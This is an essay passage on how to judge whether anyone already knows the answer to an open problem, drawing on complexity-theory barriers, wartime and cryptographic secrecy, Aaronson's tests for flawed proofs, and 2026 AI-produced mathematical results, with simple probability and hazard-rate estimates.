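When the idea needed to solve a problem is missing, people who study the problem can sometimes prove that a whole class of ideas won't work. The best-known barrier results of this kind concern P versus NP. An example of the problems involved is 3SAT, which consists of a set of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The task is to find a setting of the switches that satisfies every rule. Checking a given setting is easy, but the number of possible settings doubles with every extra switch, and every known method of finding one that works can take impractically long. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of problems whose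 solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most experts believe that P≠NP, and so that no polynomial-time method solves 3SAT, but nobody has published a proof.

An oracle is an imaginary device that instantly answers any question of one fixed kind. Many proofs about computation *relativize*, meaning they still work if every computer is given the same oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different.

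1. Suppose that some correct proof of P≠NP relativizes.
2. Then it also proves P≠NP for computers that have the first oracle.
3. But with that oracle P equals NP, so no such proof exists.

The second oracle rules out relativizing proofs of P=NP in the same way. It hides a string of *n* binary digits among the 2^*n* possible ones. A computer given the string can confirm it with one question, but a computer that has to find it may need to ask about nearly all of them.

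Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found another barrier in 1994. A popular plan for proving P≠NP was to find a property that some function in NP has but no function with a small circuit (a network of simple logic gates) has. They called such a proof *natural* if most random functions have the property and a computer can test for it fairly quickly from a table of the function's values. Cryptographers believe that some functions with small circuits can't be distinguished from random ones by any quick test. The property in a natural proof would provide such a test, because most random functions have it and functions with small circuits don't. So if the cryptographers are right, no natural proof can show that P≠NP.

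Around 1990, theorists found proofs that do not relativize. These proofs replace a logical formula with a polynomial that agrees with it whenever each variable is 0 or 1, then evaluate the polynomial at other numbers, where the formula has no meaning. In 2008, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique is not enough to settle P versus NP either. They let computers query an oracle for the values of such a polynomial as well. The known proofs of this type still work under that change (they *algebrize*), but the answer to P versus NP again depends on the oracle, so a proof that settles it must use a technique that does not algebrize.

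A barrier result supports the claim that nobody has an answer, because nobody can have found one with the methods it rules out. The 2,000 people imagined earlier each had a one in 10,000 chance of privately having the answer. If a new barrier rules out the methods that accounted for 95 per cent of each person's chance, the chance that somebody has the answer falls from 18 per cent to about 1 per cent. It may rise again, because people who read about the barrier start looking for methods that avoid it.

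In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found a way round the barriers for a closely related problem. On the same day, both released proofs that VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. Anthropic proved that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes the permanent of an *n* by *n* table must have at least exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)) gates, which grows faster than any power of *n*. Both proofs end with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book", which constructs something that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks this is how they get past the natural proofs barrier. He expected that somebody could also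 explain how they avoid an algebraic version of relativization, but he couldn't yet do so himself. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme that Ketan Mulmuley had aimed directly at this question. The barriers were real, but an expert could have known them all without learning from them that a way round was so close.

### Consequences that nobody sees

For some questions, other people would notice the effects if anybody knew the answer. Suppose a man says that a friend knows which share will double in price next week. An economist can reply that anyone who knew this would buy the share, that the buying would push up the price, and that the price has not moved. This reasoning underlies the efficient-market hypothesis, which Eugene Fama set out in 1970. Company insiders do make money from what they know, so the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which prices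 already reflect even private information, goes too far. The economist's reply is still a good answer to a stranger's tip.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about when this reasoning carries over to other fields. He didn't expect to outguess the price of a heavily traded share, but he thought he could recognise that the Bank of Japan was keeping money too tight, because nobody could get rich by correcting the bank and its governors gained little from being right. According to Yudkowsky, useful knowledge tends to go unused when decision-makers don't benefit from a better decision or can't tell which adviser knows the answer. It also tends to go unused when several groups would have to change their behaviour together and none gains by going first.

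One of his examples is a liquid feed for infants whose intestines don't work. American hospitals gave it through a vein. Its fat came from soybean oil, which damaged the infants' livers, and some of the infants died. Doctors in the field knew of a feed made with fish oil and sold in Europe, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve it until 2018. An outsider who reasoned that hospitals would be using a better feed if anybody knew of one would have been wrong for years.

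Weak incentives to study a question can also make it more plausible that nobody knows the answer. Yudkowsky could find no study of much brighter light for his partner's winter depression, which ordinary light therapy had not cured. He saw little reward for running such a trial, so he guessed that nobody had done it, rather than that researchers had tried it and found it useless. He bought more than a hundred LED bulbs, and she improved. One patient without a comparison group can't show that the bulbs were responsible, but his guess that nobody had done the study was still reasonable.

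In the formula for hearing nothing, *h* now becomes the chance that you would notice some effect if somebody had the answer. For many mathematical questions, *h* is close to zero. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that the time needed to solve 3SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm saves no time on inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, because it tries all the possibilities. No computer could hold a larger input, so somebody could have had this algorithm for decades without solving any practical problem faster.

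### Testing a claimed answer

People regularly claim to have solved famous problems, so anyone who says that a problem is still open must decide how to treat those claims. Reading every proof takes too long. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), Aaronson listed features that he looks for in the first ten minutes. Some are superficial, such as not using TeX, the standard software for typesetting mathematics. Others require knowledge of the field. The approach may conflict with a known impossibility result without addressing it, or the techniques may seem too weak for the problem. He compared the use of weak techniques to being driven blindfolded for twenty minutes from Boston and then told by a friend that you are in Beijing. You can see Chinese signs, but you have not crossed an ocean, so you are probably in Chinatown.

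On 6 August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs emailed other researchers a 103-page manuscript claiming to prove P≠NP, according to MIT News' *3 questions*. Aaronson had not studied it in detail, but in *Putting my money where my mouth isn't* he called it well written and competent about the history of the problem, then promised to add $200,000 to the million-dollar Clay prize if Deolalikar won it. A reader calculated that if Aaronson valued making his opinion clear at about $100, he must have put the chance of a correct proof at no more than 0.05 per cent.

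Within about a week the experts agreed that the proof failed. Aaronson gives two reasons in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*. Ryan Williams had pointed out that nobody can separate 3SAT from much easier problems by looking only at how its solutions are arranged, and Neil Immerman had found critical errors in the part that used logic. The most important of the eight signs, which is related to Williams's objection, is that the argument would also prove that 2SAT is hard. That conclusion is false, because there are fast methods for solving 2SAT, in which each rule involves two switches instead of three. Aaronson was fairly sure that this check had refuted every attempt he had seen.

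The manuscript showed several of the other signs. It lacked the usual structure of lemmas, theorems and proofs, as Impagliazzo had noticed, and it depended on descriptive complexity, a branch of logic in which Aaronson had seen people fool themselves before. But Aaronson wrote the eight signs after experts had found the errors, and he took at least one sign from the discussion of this paper, so it is no surprise that they fit. His bet is better evidence of his judgement because he made it before the errors were found. Even so, almost every claimed proof of P≠NP is wrong, so somebody who rejected all of them unread would also have been right about Deolalikar's.

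The usefulness of the signs depends on how often they also appear in correct proofs. Suppose that one claimed proof in 1,000 is correct, and that the signs appear in 95 per cent of the wrong ones and 30 per cent of the correct ones. A proof with the signs then has about one chance in 3,000 of being correct. A proof without them has about one chance in 70, which is much better but still leaves it very probably wrong. Aaronson likewise warned that neither failing some of his ten tests nor passing all of them settles whether a paper is right.

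In 2008, Scott Aaronson's readers debated whether his ten signs that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is wrong also applied to a correct result. Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena had found a polynomial-time test for prime numbers in 2002, and one commenter thought their paper showed three of the signs, including weak techniques. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in it on first reading.

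A clearer false alarm came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns equations of the form x − y = b, where only the remainder after division by a fixed prime counts. It says that even if some assignment of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1 per cent is NP-hard, or at least as hard as 3SAT. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, struggled to read the proof. In messages that her husband, Aaronson (2026), reproduces in *The Mathocalypse*, she complained that it cited earlier work without discussing why it could do so "despite impossibility results", and that nobody could read it without AI help. By the standards of 2008 and 2010 it looked like a paper to put aside, but it came with a Lean certificate and is correct. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential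 Time Hypothesis made a similar impression on Impagliazzo, who had noticed the missing lemmas in 2010. He called the first version completely unreadable, as 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

Aaronson's signs work because people who have solved a hard problem usually understand the field and can explain what they did. An AI system can produce a correct proof without a readable explanation, so the signs about writing are now much less useful. If a proof comes with a Lean certificate, the main remaining check is whether the formal statement is the one people care about. Szeider checked this for OpenAI's result and found that the Lean statement was correct but gave a weaker bound than the paper's main theorem. The weaker bound was still strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

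### Expert predictions and October 2026

Experts' understanding of two other problems was also tested that month. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about *n*² steps. The second, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook methods take about *n*³ steps for *n* points. In decades of trying, researchers had found only slight improvements that left the exponents at 2 and 3, and many adopted the hypothesis that no method could reduce either exponent.

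Their confidence came from reductions as well as failed attempts. A reduction is a way of turning one problem into another, and theorists had found reductions that connected 3SUM and shortest paths to many other problems. A much faster method for some of these problems would have given a faster method for 3SUM or shortest paths, and nobody had found one. One of them is to decide, for every link in a sparse network, whether it belongs to a triangle. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) write in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that many came to regard this as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field, and that "the evidence seemed good".

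Their paper refutes both hypotheses, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. They solve a version of the triangle problem in which one part of the network is much smaller than the rest, which amounts to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. A standard fast method breaks the multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones and calculates every entry. The new algorithm skips any branch that doesn't contribute to the selected entries. Theorists had built the reductions mostly to show that problems were hard, but a reduction also lets you solve one problem by solving another, so this one discovery gave faster algorithms for the whole group, including 3SUM and shortest paths. Nobody would have noticed the discovery from its practical effects. Even without the algorithm's enormous hidden constants, an exponent of 1.9992 would save less than 2 per cent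 of the running time on a list of a billion numbers.

The algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity of Arnold Schönhage's from 1981. This was a case of logical ignorance, since the necessary parts had been in print for more than 40 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities, without success. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on the difficulty of a related problem, and Claude found the algorithm in a session with no human input. A survey of everyone working on 3SUM would not have found the solver.

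There was also a barrier of sorts. Other theorists had proved that algorithms of certain restricted types need about *n*² steps for 3SUM. Those proofs are still correct, because the new algorithm is not of those types. There had even been a warning that the restrictions were too severe. One of the types may only compare sums of three numbers at a time, and in 2019 researchers showed that if it may use six, about *n* log² *n* comparisons are enough. (That result counts only comparisons, so it did not give a fast program.)

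The experts had made three claims about 3SUM that are easily confused. They said that nobody had a method with a smaller exponent, that no such method existed, and that settling the matter would be very hard. As far as anyone can tell, the first was true for decades, until Claude found the algorithm some time before Anthropic shared it with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. The second was always false. The evidence for both was the same failed attempts, which support the first far better. If hundreds of able people look for a method and none reports one, probably none of them has it, but one could still exist because they may all have been trying the wrong identities.

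Other results from that autumn show that expectations about what the answer will be have a mixed record. The expectations in this table come from Alman and Vassilevska Williams, *The Mathocalypse*, and Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026).

| Question | What experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are 3SUM and shortest paths as hard as they look? | Many expected yes | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes |
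| Can a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently, given the right table of yes-or-no answers to consult? | Most expected no | Yes |
| Can programs with very little memory do without randomness? | Hardly anyone doubted it | Yes |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, true? | Its authors predicted yes | Yes |

These cases can't give a success rate, because they include only problems that AI systems solved, presumably out of a larger number that people tried, and few of the experts had recorded a probability beforehand. They do show that people with much the same knowledge can disagree about the answer while agreeing that nobody knows it. Moshkovitz never doubted the Unique Games Conjecture and many of her colleagues did, but before September 2026 both sides would have said that nobody had settled it.

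Experts on the Unique Games Conjecture had correctly identified what earlier attempts at a proof were missing, but they could not predict from this when someone would find it. In a lecture that Aaronson describes, Moshkovitz explained where those attempts had got stuck. They had used two ways of encoding information, the Long Code and the Hadamard Code, and the new code in OpenAI's proof gets around the limitations of both. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the problem, received a text message on 11 September asking whether he was close to settling it, and at first took it for a joke. The message was one of the first signs of a rumour that OpenAI had a proof. By November Aaronson had become more careful about predictions. He recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)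 that when someone at dinner suggested an AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was still several years away, he advised against being sure, and he heard about the proof the next morning.

For P versus NP, too, he separates predicting the answer from predicting when a proof will come. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis lowered his confidence that P≠NP from 97 to 95 per cent, and the proof of VP≠VNP raised it to 96. But he would not guess whether a proof of P≠NP would come the next day or in a year.

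That uncertainty also affects how sure he or anyone else can be that nobody has a proof now. In 2010 Aaronson described P≠NP as dozens of steps beyond anything that people knew how to prove, which was a good reason to think that Deolalikar had not proved it. He named several easier results that a real proof should also yield. One of them, that nobody can efficiently rewrite a permanent as a determinant, now follows from the proofs of VP≠VNP. An expert who still treats the number of steps left as evidence that nobody has a proof must take this progress into account, and must allow for researchers, human or not, who cover the remaining steps much faster than anyone did in 2010.

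## Allowing for secret and unpublished answers, and for new ones

Some employers forbid their staff to publish what they discover. A journal search won't find these answers, and people who have promised to keep them secret will tell anyone conducting a survey that they have heard of nothing. Cryptography has the best-documented cases, because a British intelligence agency and an American company both admitted decades later what their staff had known.

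### What the codebreakers knew

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key, and almost everyone in the field assumed there was no other way. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in an internal report that the sender needed no secret if the receiver took part in the encryption, but he couldn't say how to do it. Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined GCHQ in 1973, heard about the idea within weeks and worked out a method in an evening.

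The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anybody can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it is easy only for someone who knows the two primes. In the version that later became public, for example, the receiver could pick 3 and 11 and publish their product, 33, together with the exponent 3. To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The receiver, who knows the primes, can work out that the exponent 7 undoes the exponent 3. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. With primes hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who doesn't know them can't find the decrypting exponent in a reasonable time by any published method.

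Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found their version of Cocks's method, now called RSA, in 1977. GCHQ kept its earlier work secret until December 1997. So for about four years, an academic who said that nobody knew a practical way to do public-key cryptography would have been wrong, even if she had asked every university cryptographer in the world and found none who knew one.

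IBM kept a similar secret for longer. In the early 1970s its engineers designed the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard in 1977. By 1974 they had discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the encrypted versions. If some differences turn up more often than they should, the attacker can work out parts of the key. IBM chose the cipher's central tables to resist this attack. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which also knew the technique, wanted the reasons for the choice kept secret because they would have revealed it. Some critics suspected that the agency had planted a weakness in the tables. When Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, they found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker. IBM's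 Don Coppersmith confirmed the account in 1994.

| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Secret acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | 1970 | 1976 | 1997 |
| A practical method, using primes | 1973 | 1977 | 1997 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 1994 |

The strength of the tables was a clue that somebody knew about the attack, but outsiders could recognize that clue only after they had discovered the attack themselves.

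Secret answers like these limit how much you can learn from hearing nothing. Suppose you start with a 10 per cent chance that somebody has the answer, and a 95 per cent chance of hearing about it if they do. Hearing nothing then lowers the 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If half of the original 10 per cent comes from agencies that never publish, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 5.5 per cent. The size of the secret share depends on the question. Governments had strong reasons to employ mathematicians to study ciphers and to keep the results secret, but there is no obvious reason for anyone to employ palaeontologists in secret.

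### The silence about fission

A lack of publications can be a sign that people are working on a question in secret. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by anything, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had more or less stopped publishing on fission, though physicists had produced nearly a hundred papers on it in 1939. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

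He was right about the secrecy. Szilard had been pressing his colleagues to hold back their results since 1939, and by 1940 American physicists had organised a system for withholding papers. (Stalin's spies had already reported on the British work, so the letter was not his only warning.)

Flyorov's inference was strong because he knew what the journals had looked like before. Suppose he had started with a 20 per cent chance that there was a secret project, and a 90 per cent chance that the journals would go quiet if there was one. Without a project, they might still go quiet because leading physicists had lost interest in the most exciting discovery in their field or were too busy with other war work, but suppose the chance of that was only 2 per cent. After seeing the silence, he should have put the chance of a project at 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.016), or about 92 per cent. The 2 per cent may be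 too low, since many physicists had gone to work on radar, but raising it to 10 per cent still gives a 69 per cent chance of a project.

He had detected an effort to find an answer. In April 1942 nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved one that December, and nobody had a bomb until 1945.

A group of German physicists made the opposite mistake. They thought they were ahead of the Allies. They had not even got a reactor to run by itself, and took that as a sign that nobody else could have got as far as an atomic bomb. In the summer of 1945 the British interned ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and listened through hidden microphones. On 6 August the prisoners learned from the BBC that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb had anything to do with uranium.

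An expert's failure to solve a problem is decent evidence that the problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that nobody else has solved it, unless the others had similar resources. The American project employed more than 100,000 people, and the German one was tiny by comparison. The Germans also couldn't learn anything from the lack of news, because the Allies would have hidden a success as carefully as a failure. Flyorov had less information about the Allies than a German spy might have had, but he compared the same journals across two periods, while Heisenberg's group judged the Allies by its own progress.

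### Two manuscripts on the Riemann Hypothesis

In 2026 a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, stayed secret for days, whereas the secrets at GCHQ lasted decades. On 12 August, *Scientific American* published Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, which accurately explained that Claude had made significant progress on a related problem but could not prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof 100 days later, on 20 November.

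Levent Alpöge is a number theorist who joined Anthropic in 2026. As a student he had planned to attack the Riemann Hypothesis decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful. He and Claude needed less than six weeks, starting from somebody else's result. On 6 October OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) mentions that it included a proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Such zeros would have been a particular kind of exception to a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alpöge recognised the argument as a weak relative of one Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a simpler counterpart of the problem.

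To show that a certain equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution. If the polynomial has degree 1,000, it has at most 1,000 zeros, so the equation has at most 1,000 solutions. But if each zero counts ten times, because the polynomial is very flat there, the limit drops to 100. Mathematicians normally check this multiplicity by differentiating, and nobody knew how to do anything like that with whole numbers. OpenAI's argument did not need it. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a long chain of operations called theta lifts, where each link plays the role of one more repetition of a zero. Claude proposed how long to make the chain. Alpöge has said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end and that he has not mastered parts of the mathematics.

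They finished on the night of 15–16 November but didn't announce the result until the 20th because the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", as Torres quotes Alpöge. He then published a four-page note and a 14-part archive, which held nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to the Indian news agency IANS (2026). There was no paper for people to read. On the day of release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three new results in order of how well mathematicians had digested them, with this one last.

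On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of the proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that six proof-checking programs had accepted it by the next day. He has also been writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove, though the Lean code proves them.

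Somebody knew the answer on 17 November, even though no human being understood the whole proof. Alpöge knew that the Riemann Hypothesis was true as soon as Lean accepted the code, just as somebody who does a long multiplication on a reliable calculator knows the product. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. By that definition, the world still lacked a proof after the Lean community had certified one. Their complaint is fair, but it concerns knowing why the hypothesis is true rather than whether it is.

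### Masullo's draft

A second manuscript, *The Music of the Primes*, came out a few hours after Alpöge's. Alessandro Masullo had begun it about twelve years earlier as a graduate student at Stanford under the number theorist Brian Conrad. It is 940 pages long and aims to prove a version of the hypothesis that covers more functions than Alpöge's. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the draft on his teaching blog. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that Conrad had been "looking closely at it for months", that Masullo had used no AI, and that "it is so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to enough experts before announcing it.

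Mathematicians who read the draft with the help of AI models reported problems about eight hours later. The fullest later account is 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026). Citing a summary by the mathematician John Baez, it lists a key calculation that may be wrong and a step that does not follow. The part meant to reach the final conclusion contains only placeholder text, with no statement or proof of the main theorem. Masullo said that the paper was not fit to submit or circulate and that he had known it contained many errors. 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) gives a milder version, in which he knew of scattered gaps and had hoped to close them within a year. As of 25 November, Conrad was telling reporters that a major revision was under way. The draft is therefore an attempt at a proof, and nobody can yet say whether its main ideas will turn out to be correct.

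Before 20 November, a search of the journals would have found neither manuscript. A survey like Dmitri's might well have included Conrad, but he had every reason to keep a former student's unfinished work private. If he had told someone about it on 17 November, and she had concluded that a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis probably existed, she would have been right only by luck, because the only proof was in Alpöge's files. Rumoured answers usually turn out to be only attempts, and a careful expert's good opinion of a manuscript, even after months of reading, does not settle whether it contains an answer.

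Official lists, by contrast, are slow to record new answers. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven "Millennium" problems, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved after the Lean community had certified the proof. Its rules require publication in a suitable journal, two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Until at least late 2028, somebody who relied only on the institute's list could still say that nobody knew the answer.

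### Answers held by AI companies

The collection that OpenAI released on 6 October contained 722 manuscripts. Torres cites *Quanta Magazine*'s count of 377 results, so some results may have more than one manuscript. All of them came from a model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. At three hours each, 377 results would take one ChatGPT Pro session about seven weeks, not counting failed attempts.

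Until the release, one company held the answers to hundreds of questions that specialists still called open. OpenAI spent some of that time consulting an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton about how to publish them, which was considerate but kept the answers private for longer. Specialists surveyed about any of those questions would have unanimously and wrongly said that nobody knew the answer. Their mistakes would also have been correlated. Someone who checked fifty problems in September and found no solutions would have felt fairly safe assuming that the fifty-first was unsolved too, but one unreleased model could have solved many of the fifty.

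Answers that take little work to find are also hard to keep track of. When a problem took years to solve, somebody would notice the solution through the solver's colleagues, seminars or half-finished drafts. An answer that takes three hours of computing may sit in a file that nobody has opened. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, another Millennium problem, was a much larger effort, with roughly 10,000 agents running at once. By Shepherd's account, it still took less than five days: 88 hours to reach a proposed solution and 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

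AI services make it harder to tell who knew something first, because researchers type their unpublished work into them. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether private sessions that he and Alpöge had held with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had informed the company's result. Biologists had a similar dispute in September, when Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, as calling it "essentially the same finding" as work that his team had shared with Claude but not yet published.

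Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biologists could not read them. Nobody outside the company can easily check this. But if Mestre is right that the findings match, the announcement was wrong about novelty whichever account is correct, because a group in Copenhagen already had the result. Anthropic could not have learned this by searching published papers and databases. As of early October nobody had said what the enzyme system does, and it was probably still true that nobody knew.

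On 5 December, the two companies disclosed something closer to the old secrets of IBM and GCHQ. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers are unaffected. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), British officials confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The *Financial Times* reported that it does not break RSA-2048, a common form of the method that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1977.

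The public can now know that some algorithms in use are weak, but not which ones. Anyone who says that nobody can attack a particular older cipher faster than the published methods allow must take the disclosure into account, unless the reports exclude that cipher. A reader who thinks like Flyorov might also have noticed an earlier hint. On 2 December, three days before the statement, the NSA urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The agency's sudden hurry may have meant that it knew of a weakness, though it might equally have been worried about progress in quantum computers.

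Two companies found weaknesses separately in the same period, which suggests that the means of finding them are becoming common and that others may have found some too. If only one company had succeeded, it might have had a lucky idea. The two companies' proofs of VP≠VNP on the same day also suggested that the means were spreading. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

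### How long a claim stays true

Even if a claim that nobody knows the answer passes every check and is true when made, it can become false later. How long it stays true depends on the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a problem still open is solved. At a constant 1 per cent a year, ten of every 1,000 open problems are solved in the first year, about ten of the remaining 990 are solved in the second, and half are still open after 69 years.

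A simple rule for a single old problem uses only the problem's age. It assumes that you are equally likely to come across the problem at any moment while it is open.

1. Let the problem be *T* years old. It falls within the next *t* years only if its whole life is shorter than *T* + *t* years.
2. In that case you have arrived after more than *T*/(*T* + *t*) of its life has gone by.
3. Since every point is equally likely, the chance of arriving that late is 1 − *T*/(*T* + *t*), which equals *t*/(*T* + *t*).

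Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859, so it was 167 years old in 2026. The rule gives a chance of 1/168, or about 0.6 per cent, for the next year, and an even chance for the next 167 years. For the 41 days that Alpöge and Claude took, it gives 0.07 per cent. Claude's estimate, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was 0.05 per cent, close to what the rule gives from the problem's age alone.

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, covers a larger number of problems. It records when mathematicians proposed and resolved conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The times fitted fairly well with each open conjecture having a constant chance of being resolved, about 0.7 per cent a year, which leaves half still open after about 100 years. AI Impacts warns that the sample is biased. One likely bias is that conjectures settled within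 a month rarely become famous enough for an encyclopedia, so conjectures in general must be resolved faster than this.

The two approaches agree almost exactly for the Riemann Hypothesis, but only because it happens to be the right age. A constant rate gives every conjecture, new or old, the same 0.7 per cent chance of being solved within a year. The age rule gives a five-year-old conjecture one chance in six, because a problem nobody has worked on for long may turn out to be easy. Something like the age rule is more plausible for obscure problems like most of Erdős's, which differ greatly in difficulty. Age is less informative when the problems are all famous and hard.

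People who made forecasts in 2026 expected faster progress than either. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The age rule, applied to the five problems left after Navier–Stokes and counted from 1859, 1950, 1965, 1971 and 2000, gives a combined chance of about 9 per cent for a full year. The superforecasters' estimate covered less than a full year, so it was somewhat higher than the rule's, but by less than one might have expected after a year in which AI had changed so much. Terence Tao guessed 2050 for the Riemann Hypothesis, while forecasters on Metaculus estimated about 2035 a week before the release.

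The table converts each of these into a hazard rate. The rates assume that 2050 and 2035 were dates by which a proof had a 50 per cent chance of being found, which may be more precise than Tao intended. The last column gives the time after which a claim that was certainly true when made has a 5 per cent chance of being out of date.

| Basis | Chance of a solution within a year | Time until a 5% chance of being out of date |
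|---|---|---|
| Age of the Riemann Hypothesis | 0.6% | 9 years |
| AI Impacts' conjectures | 0.7% | 7 years |
| Tao's guess of 2050 | 3% | 21 months |
| Metaculus, 2035 | 7% | 8 months |
| The 68 hard Erdős problems, August to October 2026 | about 75% | about two weeks |

The bottom row is based on actual results. People and AI systems found the 17 solutions to problems in Bloom's benchmark within about two and a half months. At the rate in AI Impacts' data, they would have solved about a tenth of one problem in that time.

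### Why age misleads when the means of discovery change

The age rule treats the coming year like each of the previous 167. For nearly all of that time, the people working on the Riemann Hypothesis were a few hundred number theorists using pencil and paper, and later computers that could calculate but not look for proofs. Their failures are good evidence about what another year of the same work would have achieved, but very weak evidence about a method that nobody had tried before 2026.

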